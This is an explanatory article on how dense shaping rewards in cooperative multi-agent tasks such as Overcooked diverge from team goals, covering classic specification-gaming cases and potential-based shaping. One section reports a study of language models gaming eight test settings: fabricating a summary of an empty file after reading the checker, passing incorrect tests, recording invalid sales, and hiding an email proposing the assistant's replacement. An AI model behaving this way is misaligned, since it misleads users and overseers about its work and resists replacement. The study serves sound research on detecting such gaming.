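# Dense proxy rewards in cooperative multi-agent tasks: how they diverge from the team's goal, and how to detect it

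## Dense rewards, proxies and coordination goals

A dense proxy reward is a series of small rewards that a designer gives artificial agents for steps toward a goal, because success is too rare for the agents to learn from. In cooperative tasks, the agents share the goal, such as two cooks making a soup together or a squad winning a battle. The small rewards usually speed up learning, but sometimes the team becomes very good at collecting them without ever finishing the task. Teams are more exposed to this problem than single agents in one respect, because a step such as handing over an ingredient helps only if a teammate then uses it.

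### Learning from reward, alone and in a team

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over an episode, or whole run of play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

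The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. During training, most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With the common discount factor γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 7.3. Researchers often measure final performance by adding up the team's rewards without discounting them.

The usual formal model for teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Sheng and Paleja (2026) define for n agents in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. At each step, agent i receives a local observation oⁱ, which may show only part of the state s, and picks an action aⁱ from its policy πᵢ(aⁱ | oⁱ). The agents' joint action **a** determines the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a single shared reward, R(s, **a**). The aim is to find policies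 that maximise the expected discounted sum of this reward over the episode.

Agents can see much more in some tasks than in others. In the experiments in *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), each cook in a kitchen game observes the full kitchen, while each unit in a combat game observes only its surroundings. The cooks still do not observe what their partner is about to do.

A *coordination goal* is an outcome that depends on how the agents' actions fit together, so the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In a purely competitive game, the AI player picks the branch where it expects 3 points, and a blunder by the opponent raises that to 7. In a game with a common payoff, the AI player picks the branch where it expects 8 points, and a blunder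 by the partner cuts that to 1. All the agents in a team start training unskilled, so blunders are normal at first.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues also built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that has become a standard test of cooperation. Two cooks move around a small grid. Each has six actions: four moves, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. Interacting lets the cook take an onion or a dish from a dispenser, put an object down on a counter, or add an onion to a pot. Once a pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A cook then scoops it into a dish and delivers it to the serving counter for 20 points. The cooks try to deliver as many soups as they can in an episode, which normally lasts 400 steps.

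The original paper used five layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks often collide, and Coordination Ring requires them to agree on a direction of travel. In Counter Circuit, it is more efficient to pass onions over a counter than to carry them around it. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate, complete kitchen, with two pots in the middle that both can reach. One cook is closer to a serving counter and the other is closer to the onions, so they do best by specialising, though either could make a soup alone.

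Forced Coordination removes that option. The players are on opposite sides of a counter that neither can cross. The supplier's side has the onions and dishes, and the cook's side has the pots and the serving area. Every onion and dish has to go over the counter, so neither player can deliver anything without the other.

### Why success is rare

In Forced Coordination, a single soup requires at least seventeen interactions, split between two agents and done in a workable order, with walking in between. Each onion requires four, because the supplier takes it from the dispenser and lays it on the counter, and the cook picks it up and drops it in the pot. Three onions therefore require twelve. Passing a dish across the counter adds three (take, lay down, pick up), and the cook then fills the dish and delivers it, which adds two.

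An untrained agent acts roughly at random. Over 400 steps with six possible actions, it will press "interact" about 67 times, often while facing something useless, and some of those presses will undo earlier progress by lifting an onion back off the counter. Two such agents are very unlikely to complete all seventeen interactions.

A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than its current estimate for that situation. If every episode earns zero reward, no action does better than any other, and the updates contain no information about cooking.

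An occasional lucky delivery is of limited help because, as Sheng and Paleja point out, a rare success under a shared reward may not show which interactions produced it. An agent that did nothing can also get credit. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents directly alongside a competent model of a human player, the agents on most layouts never became good at the game and left the human model to earn the reward alone. The exception was the Forced Coordination layout, because the team earns no reward there if one partner is idle.

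### Paying for the steps

The reward for delivering a soup is the *task reward*, which is given for the outcome the designer wants. It is also a *sparse reward* because it arrives only at rare events. The common remedy is to add a *dense reward*, which arrives often. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes dense rewards as often necessary for an agent to discover a sparse or delayed objective within a practical training budget. A *shaping reward* is a dense reward that designers add to the task reward to speed up learning. The simplest kind is the *event bonus*, a fixed reward given each time a named event occurs.

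Overcooked has had event bonuses from the start. Carroll and colleagues rewarded agents for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. They intended these bonuses to be temporary and reduced them steadily to zero, over the first 2.5 to 3.5 million steps when agents trained with copies of themselves. Not all later experiments phase the bonuses out; Urgun kept them constant throughout training. The standard amounts are as follows.

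| Event | Points | Times needed for one soup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an ingredient in a pot | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Picking up a dish when one is useful | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Picking up a cooked soup | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Delivering a three-onion soup | 20 | 1 | 20 |

A team that makes one soup properly earns 17 points in small bonuses along the way and 20 points at the end, so the bonuses make up nearly half of its total.

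An experiment by Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, shows how much the bonuses matter for learning. They trained teams on two layouts, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, with MAPPO, a widely used learning algorithm for teams. Each run lasted 409,600 time steps, or 1,024 full episodes. They used five random seeds for each layout and tested every trained team on 30 episodes.

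With the task reward alone, no team delivered a valid soup in testing, so the average return was 0.0 in both layouts. When Urgun and Gungor added the standard bonuses, split equally between the two cooks, the average rose to 65.6 in Forced Coordination and 194.8 in Asymmetric Advantages, or roughly three and ten soups per episode. Returns varied widely between seeds (standard deviations of 32.7 and 113.0), but the improvement over zero is clear.

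The zero in Asymmetric Advantages is the more surprising of the two, because a cook there can make a soup alone, with about nine interactions and no handover. None of the teams learned to do this. The length of the chain of interactions is apparently enough to prevent learning, even without the added difficulty of needing a partner.

Two things limit what we can conclude from these zeros, and the first is the training budget. Carroll and colleagues trained some of their agents for 5 to 11 million steps, more than ten times as long as these runs, and with bonuses. Urgun and Gungor later doubled the training time for several of their shaped rewards, but not for the task reward alone, so we can't tell from their data whether agents trained longer on that reward would have made a first soup by chance and learned from it.

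The other limit is that not every cooperative task is like this. The same study included Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents on a 10-by-10 grid must stand at the same piece of food and load it together, three times within 50 steps. This is also a coordination goal, but a short one. Agents trained on the task reward alone reached a normalised return of 0.704 out of 1, against 0.664 with a hand-designed shaping reward, a gap well within the variation between seeds. Shaping sped up learning but left the final return about the same. The researchers had chosen a grid size on which agents could measurably learn, so agents on a larger grid might have needed more help. The case for dense rewards depends on the task, and is strongest when success comes only after a long sequence of actions.

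### Goodhart's law

The risk in rewarding intermediate steps is known in economics as Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, which the British economist Charles Goodhart presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) says that a regularity noticed in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had been trying to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily, and the relationship then broke down, most severely for the chosen measure. Goodhart's own account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes the law as a humorous throwaway line with only limited observation behind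 it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers at least four distinct mechanisms, but Strathern's version is enough to describe the problem in the kitchen. Among teams that are trying to serve soup, those that put more onions in pots will generally serve more of it. Once the onions themselves earn points, a team has a reason to place them whether or not any soup follows.

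### Proxy reward, specification gaming and reward hacking

A *proxy reward* is the reward that training optimises as a stand-in for the designer's goal. For an Overcooked team with bonuses, the proxy is the task reward plus the bonuses. The usual measure of success is the *task return*, the task reward summed over an episode.

The task return is itself a good but imperfect proxy. Carroll and colleagues used it to measure the ability to coordinate, and their agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a model of a human player. A team can therefore maximise the number of soups it delivers and still fall short if its designers wanted a good partner for people. For most purposes, however, the number of soups tracks the goal closely enough to show when the bonuses have led a team away from it.

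*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally written without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who is rewarded for correct homework answers copied from another student, but has learned nothing. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which has done its job. They also name badly designed reward shaping as one cause. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*, meaning that an agent makes no lasting gain by going round in a loop.

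*Reward hacking* is specification gaming that exploits a reward signal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Other specification gaming involves no reward. For example, a language model that is no longer being trained and cheats to pass a user's tests is gaming the user's instructions, but it receives no reward for doing so.

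In practice, many writers treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first term for behaviour during training and the second for behaviour after deployment, and adds that the deployed behaviour may often originate in training. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that using one term for both can mislead, because a model that cheats on a stated task did not necessarily learn to cheat from a faulty training reward. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can produce the same behaviour. A faulty reward can also teach a model to flatter its users, which is undesirable but isn't cheating on any task they set. The distinction hardly matters for cooks in a simulated kitchen, whose only instruction is the reward, but it matters more for teams of language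 models, which also receive instructions in words.

A team can fail at the task without gaming the proxy reward. The teams that scored 0.0 on the task reward had never learned to cook and had exploited nothing. A team that repeatedly collects bonuses but delivers no soup gets the same task return, so the two cases can be distinguished only by recording the bonuses separately.

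## Classic cases of reward collected without the task

The best-known cases of agents collecting reward without doing the task predate the Overcooked experiments, and most involve a single agent. They are simple enough to show which part of the reward was flawed. In some, the designers did not penalize undoing progress. In others, they rewarded an event that the agent could repeat, or used a measure of success that a wrong outcome also satisfied.

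### Progress that is free to undo

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent had to balance and steer at the same time, so an untrained agent would almost never reach the goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away.

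Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of every circle points towards the goal, wherever the goal is. The agent earned reward on that part and was not penalised on the rest, so it could earn the same reward again on the next lap. They evidently looked at the bicycle's path, since they give the size of the circles, and they blamed the reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their remark that the behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent that reached the goal.

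Later retellings change the bicycle story. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of such cases, the bicycle circles around the goal instead of the starting point. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University (Parr, 2024), the designers reward the agent for balancing. The agent then rides in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall, and the rewards for balancing add up to more than the reward for arriving.

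The two versions need different fixes. Penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal would fix the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm described. It would do little in Parr's version, where the agent is rewarded simply for staying upright and doesn't have to undo any progress to collect more. There, the designer would have to shrink or cap the balance rewards.

### Payments that the agent can repeat

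The soccer case is the earliest of these set in a team game. The designers wanted a player that scores goals but rewarded it for touching the ball, although having the ball helps a team only if a pass or a shot follows. The player learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible, and never tried to score.

The origin of this story is hard to pin down, but the best attribution is to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). *Specification Gaming Examples* cites their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, as the source. This theoretical paper examines which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged, and its abstract attributes some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. People sometimes link the story to David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team in RoboCup-98, a simulated soccer competition, but their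 own paper on that team, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), does not report it.

The case is also poorly documented. Neither the list nor Parr, who retells the case, gives a score or a training time, or explains how the designers noticed the behavior. It is a good example of a reward that an agent can collect repeatedly, but it is weak evidence about teams, because both accounts describe a single player and we don't know what its teammates did or whether they were learning too.

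Andre and Teller did pay their players for kicking the ball, and their paper is useful for the precautions they took. They used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by recombining parts of the ones that score well. Each team consisted of eleven programs, one per player. Scoring even one goal by chance was so unlikely that they described it as a "needle in a haystack search problem", so they also gave credit for smaller achievements. From least to most important, these were:

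- getting near the ball
- kicking the ball
- keeping the ball in the opponents' half
- turning and running at least once
- scoring a goal
- winning the game

The scores were scaled so that each item outweighed all the items before it combined, so once a team could score goals, its kicks made no appreciable difference to its ranking.

In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller add that the kicking score had a fixed best value, so a player could not keep accumulating credit all game. A kick also counted only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot earned nothing. The team finished mid-table at RoboCup-98, with one win, one draw and one loss. Andre and Teller did not compare it with a team that lacked these limits, so the result doesn't prove that the limits were necessary.

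The best-documented case of a reward that an agent can collect repeatedly comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

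The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit. It turned in a large circle and timed its movement to knock each one over just as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

The game restored the targets automatically, so the boat, unlike the bicycle, did not have to undo anything. Penalizing backward movement might have discouraged some of the circling, but the direct fix is to reward each target only once.

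The boat example also shows how little designers can learn from a score alone. A brilliant racing agent would have beaten human players too, so the 20 percent advantage looked like success, and the fault was visible only in how the boat drove. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about surprising solutions in general, saying there is no objective way to separate the desirable ones from the undesirable ones. They put gaming on the same spectrum as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which startled experts and was pivotal in the program's second game against Lee Sedol.

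Human players could presumably have circled in the lagoon too, but nearly all of them want to finish the race. OpenAI suggested using that preference by training agents to imitate people or by having people rate the agent's episodes. A very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling, though the post reports no test of this.

### Measurements that a wrong outcome satisfies

The Lego case did not depend on repeating a rewarded action. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to reach for one Lego brick, grasp it and stack it on another. The arm had nine controllable joints, three of them in its fingers.

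Krakovna and colleagues describe a failure in a brick-stacking task. The designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. That face is one brick's height off the table when the red brick sits on the blue one, but also when the red brick lies upside down on the table. The agent flipped the brick, which is much easier than stacking it. The height measurement could not distinguish the two outcomes, but the mistake is obvious in a video clip.

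A better measurement would also check that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to omit one of these conditions. A designer who pictures the brick being stacked normally may not think to check for an upside-down one.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes other cases with the same fault. A robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table moved the table instead. An automatic program repairer had to fix a sorting program, and a checker tested whether the output was in order. The repaired program returned an empty list, which passed.

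### Which faults would a sparse reward share?

If the boat had earned points only for crossing the finish line, or the bicycle only for reaching the goal, neither agent would have gained anything by circling. Undoing progress without penalty and collecting the same reward repeatedly are therefore mainly problems with dense rewards, which reward the agent before it has finished. A sparse reward has a similar problem only if the agent can repeat the final event, for example by lifting a stacked brick off and stacking it again. However, agents trained with a sparse reward may never learn the task, like the kitchen teams that trained without bonuses and delivered no soup.

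Rewarding a high bottom face only once, at the end of the episode, would still encourage the agent to flip the brick. Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction, treating the boat as an example of badly designed shaping and the brick as a failure to describe the final outcome. Potential-based shaping would likewise help with the boat and the bicycle but could not correct a faulty measure of success.

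Even an accurate measurement can reward the wrong behavior. In another case in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated footballer had to beat a goalkeeper one-on-one. It kicked the ball out of play, so the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it back in, which gave the footballer a clear shot at the empty goal. The resulting goal is real, so no reward for scoring, dense or sparse, would distinguish this tactic from the skill the designers wanted.

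Dense rewards make bad measurements more likely because they require more measurements. A designer who rewards four intermediate steps has to define four events correctly as well as the final outcome.

### From a list of cases to rates

Many of these cases are well known because Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected them in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). She published the list in April 2018, and it had about 60 entries by April 2020. Anyone can submit a case through an online form. Each entry has a short description, the original source and usually the name of whoever suggested it.

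The list is good evidence that gaming occurs with many kinds of algorithm and task. It doesn't show how often gaming occurs, because people submit the cases where something went wrong and nobody counts the others. The short descriptions also introduce errors, as the one about the bicycle shows.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner) measures how often language models exploit unintended ways to score highly, using eight settings built to allow this. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, from several leading companies. Each model worked alone rather than in a team. Most of the models date from 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation.

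| Setting | Intended behaviour | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Give every customer a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarise three articles, and skip or report the one whose file is empty | Inventing a summary of the missing article |
| Email assistant | Show the user the emails worth reading | Hiding a suggestion to replace the email assistant more often than one to replace a Slack assistant |
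| Sales | Record the day's valid sales | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding (easy problems) | Write a correct program | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Coding (hard problems) | As above | As above |
| Multiple choice (answers) | Choose the correct answer | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice (actions) | Choose the aligned action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

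The faults here mostly resemble the one in the Lego task, because a check accepts an outcome nobody wanted. In the data entry setting, the prompt states that a checking program will run later, and the model can read that program. The program requires three entries of 200 to 500 characters each but does not check their content. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

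In the customer service and email settings, a model might leave out a link for innocent reasons, so no single conversation is proof. The researchers compared how often the model left out the link under two conditions and counted only the difference.

Every model sometimes gamed in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Average rates were highest for the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions with a high-scoring wrong answer, and sales.

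Some of these results depend on how one reads the instructions. The sales prompt makes reaching the quota the model's top priority, and by default its only restriction on large discounts is an instruction to "avoid" them. A model that records a heavily discounted sale could be weighing these two instructions against each other instead of exploiting a loophole. The researchers accept that some ambiguities may remain, but note that in most settings at least one model had a low rate, which suggests the intended behaviour was clear enough.

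### Gaming without a reward

The bicycle agent learned to circle because each rewarded lap made circling more likely. The models in the eight settings were no longer in training, so a model that games such a test must be using habits from its earlier training, working out during the test what would score well, or both.

To see whether training matters, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the later model was made by training the earlier one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding problems. The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170% (nearly triple the earlier rate). The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, where the tests most resemble the training.

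This is good evidence that reinforcement learning increases gaming, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to cheat. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model that can't do a task at all can't game it, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The researchers also couldn't inspect the training of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded rather than from general habits of reasoning. They do cite more direct evidence from Anthropic, which attributed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for specific test cases at least partly to training that had rewarded it.

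More reasoning during the test had a weaker effect. All six models that the researchers tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more without reasoning than with it.

Designers who find a bicycle going in circles can correct the reward and retrain the agent, but people who use a finished language model can usually change only its instructions. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not complete, gaming in the data entry setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Forbidding the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting. Both instructions worked less well on the coding problems, where some models kept passing the incorrect test. Forbidding an exploit also requires knowing about it in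 advance, and the designers of the boat race and the Lego task learned of theirs only after the agents had found them.

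## Why a repeatable bonus can outweigh finishing the task

A team can earn more from a bonus for an intermediate step than from finishing the task, even when each bonus is much smaller than the reward for finishing. This happens when agents can collect the bonus many times in the time it takes to finish once, as the circling bicycle and the ball-touching soccer player did. Simple arithmetic shows when a bonus will have this effect and why some remedies are more reliable than others.

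### The onion loop

This invented example uses Overcooked's 400-step episodes and 20-point soups. Two cooks work on opposite sides of a counter. To encourage them to pass onions across, the designer gives the team a bonus of b points for each handoff, which happens when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up.

If the cooks do the job properly, they deliver a soup every 40 steps and hand over three onions for each one. In 400 steps they deliver 10 soups and make 30 handoffs, for a return of 200 + 30b. Alternatively, they can pass a single onion back and forth, completing a handoff every 4 steps. They then make 100 handoffs and no soup, for a return of 100b. The loop wins when

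100b > 200 + 30b, or b > 200/70 ≈ 2.86.

| Bonus per handoff | Return from 10 soups and 30 handoffs | Return from 100 handoffs and no soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 260 | 200 |
| 4 | 320 | 400 |

With a bonus of 4, the team that delivers nothing earns 80 points more than the team that delivers ten soups. The loop earns 4 points every 4 steps, while cooking earns 32 points (one soup and three handoffs) every 40 steps. A designer might miss this because a soup is worth five times as much as the bonus.

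The largest safe bonus also shrinks as the agents get faster at looping. If both cooks stand facing the counter, a handoff needs only two steps, one to lay the onion down and one to pick it up. They can then make 200 handoffs in an episode, and the threshold falls to 200/170, or about 1.18. A designer who tests a bonus of 2 on slow agents could therefore approve it and later find that faster ones exploit it.

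### Discounting favours early payments

Discounting during training makes the loop more attractive. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the reward for the loop's first handoff, at step 4, keeps 81% of its value, while the reward for the first soup, at step 40, keeps 13%.

To calculate the new thresholds, suppose the working cooks hand over onions at steps 5, 10 and 15 of each 40-step cycle and deliver the soup at step 40. This gives the following discounted values.

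| γ | Ten soups | 30 handoffs while cooking | 100 handoffs in the loop | Loop wins if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 200 | 30b | 100b | 2.86 |
| 0.99 | 39.7 | 8.1b | 23.9b | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 2.1b | 4.4b | 1.29 |

A bonus of 2 is safe without discounting, but at γ = 0.95 the loop is worth 8.8 and cooking is worth 7.2. A designer who checks a bonus only against undiscounted totals can therefore approve one that makes the loop the best policy in training.

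### Settling in the loop when cooking would pay more

Even below the threshold, a team may learn the loop and keep repeating it. With a bonus of 2 and no discounting, the loop earns half a point per step. A soup and its three handoffs earn 26 points, so cooking earns more than the loop only if the team can make a soup in fewer than 52 steps. Skilled cooks need 40 steps, but a team that is still learning might need 100, and it would lose reward by leaving the loop to practise.

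The team is also likely to discover the loop before it finishes the task, because a handoff takes two interactions, while a soup in the Forced Coordination layout takes at least seventeen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains how early rewards steer Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state (the *Q-value*). If all the estimates start at zero, any positive reward raises the estimate for the action that earned it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, so it repeats that one and tries the others less often. This helps when the reward points towards the goal, but it can also keep the agent in a loop.

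Hilda Osei's *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes an agent that learns the easier of two behaviours. A simulated robot has 40 steps to clean four patches of dirt from a 5-by-5 grid. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, or simply cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so both methods raise it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

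Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt and the other always delivered it to the bin. Covering had a final sensor score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while delivering had a sensor score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The proxy therefore rewarded covering only slightly more than delivering. Even so, an agent trained on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes covered two patches and delivered none. An agent exploring at random easily discovers covering, which takes one action, but rarely manages to reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and deposit it. Osei reports only one such agent on one layout, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

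### Potential-based shaping

The onion loop pays because handing the onion back earns as much as handing it over. Potential-based shaping makes the agents repay a bonus when they undo the step that earned it. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following reward whenever the agents move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ must be the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses.

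Suppose one cook supplies the onions and the other has the pots. The potential is b when the onion is on the side with the pots and 0 when it is on the supplier's side. Without discounting, passing the onion forward gives a reward of b and passing it back gives −b, so the rewards from 100 handoffs (50 each way) sum to zero.

Passing the onion back and forth still gains nothing overall when rewards are discounted. With b = 4 and γ = 0.99, passing it forward gives a reward of 3.96 and passing it back gives a penalty of 4. If the onion is passed back one step later, the discounted penalty is also 3.96, so the two cancel. If it stays on the far side longer, the penalty for passing it back is discounted more, but each step of waiting adds a penalty of 0.04, which makes up the difference.

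The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, which starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a *telescoping sum*. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agents cannot influence the state they start in, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The difference in return between any two policies therefore stays the same, and so does the ranking of all policies. As Klassen points out, this also means that a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

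In a working kitchen, the potential could be b times the number of onions on the side with the pots, including those in a pot. Delivering a soup removes three onions, which lowers the potential by 3b. With b = 4, the team earns 12 points for three handoffs and then 20 − 12 = 8 points on delivery, which is still 20 points per soup. Ten soups earn 200 and the loop earns 0, whatever the value of b. The bonus gives the team some of its reward early and subtracts the same amount when the soup is delivered.

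Shaping has to cancel the bonus for reaching a high-potential state before the episode ends, or it can change which outcome the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

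Setting the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out, fixes this. In the kitchen, the team then loses b for every onion still on the side with the pots at step 400. Without that deduction, and with b = 4, a team could get more reward from piling up 51 onions there than from ten soups, if the kitchen had room for them.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every task. Any other shaping reward can make a worse policy the best one in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others. For example, a plain handoff bonus of 2 is not potential-based, yet cooking remains the best policy in the original example without discounting. The same bonus fails once the cooks can make a handoff every two steps.

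*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the earlier theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows how the task works therefore has more freedom to change the reward, but has to know the task well enough to rule out a faster loop.

Potential-based shaping can't widen the gap between a good policy and a bad one, so it can only help by guiding exploration. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial Q-values. A badly chosen potential therefore gives the agent misleading initial estimates, which can make learning very slow.

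Choosing a good potential is also difficult. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, but finding it amounts to solving the task, so designers use rough estimates such as the distance to the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that discounting can make even a sensible estimate misleading, because small improvements can earn a negative reward when potentials are positive. At γ = 0.99, moving from a state with a potential of 100 to one with a potential of 100.5 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505.

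### What changes in a team

With several learning agents, each agent may have no single best policy, so researchers often ask whether shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, no matter how many agents receive it. They hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the telescoping sum to the remaining agent. Shaping shifts the return of all that agent's policies by the same amount, so its best reply to the others does not change. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved the same result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and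 allowed each agent to have a different potential.

This guarantee also preserves bad equilibria. In Forced Coordination, the cook can't raise the team's return if the supplier never passes anything, and the supplier can't raise it if the cook never cooks. Both agents doing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one after potential-based shaping. In a team with one shared reward and one shared potential, the best joint policy also remains the best, but shaping doesn't guarantee that the agents will find it.

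Devlin and Kudenko tested which equilibrium agents reach in a small two-player game. The first player starts by choosing between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each player picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. A mismatch is not an equilibrium because the first player would do better by choosing the safe branch.

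The researchers trained pairs of Q-learning agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 72% reached the best outcome (10 points) |
| Potential that favours matching | 100% reached the best outcome |
| Potential that favours failing to match | 0% reached the best outcome, and the agents settled on the safe branch (9 points) |
| Ordinary bonus for failing to match | The agents learned not to match (−10 points) |

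The misleading potential and the ordinary bonus both encouraged the agents not to match, but only the bonus made this worthwhile. The bonus gave them 10 points for entering the risky branch and 30 for failing to match, which more than made up for the loss of 10. The misleading potential still steered the agents away from the best equilibrium while they were exploring. They lost only one point as a result, but the gap between equilibria could be much larger in another game.

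The agents with the misleading potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for those without shaping, but that potential never led to the best outcome. A designer who looked only at how quickly training settled would still have preferred it.

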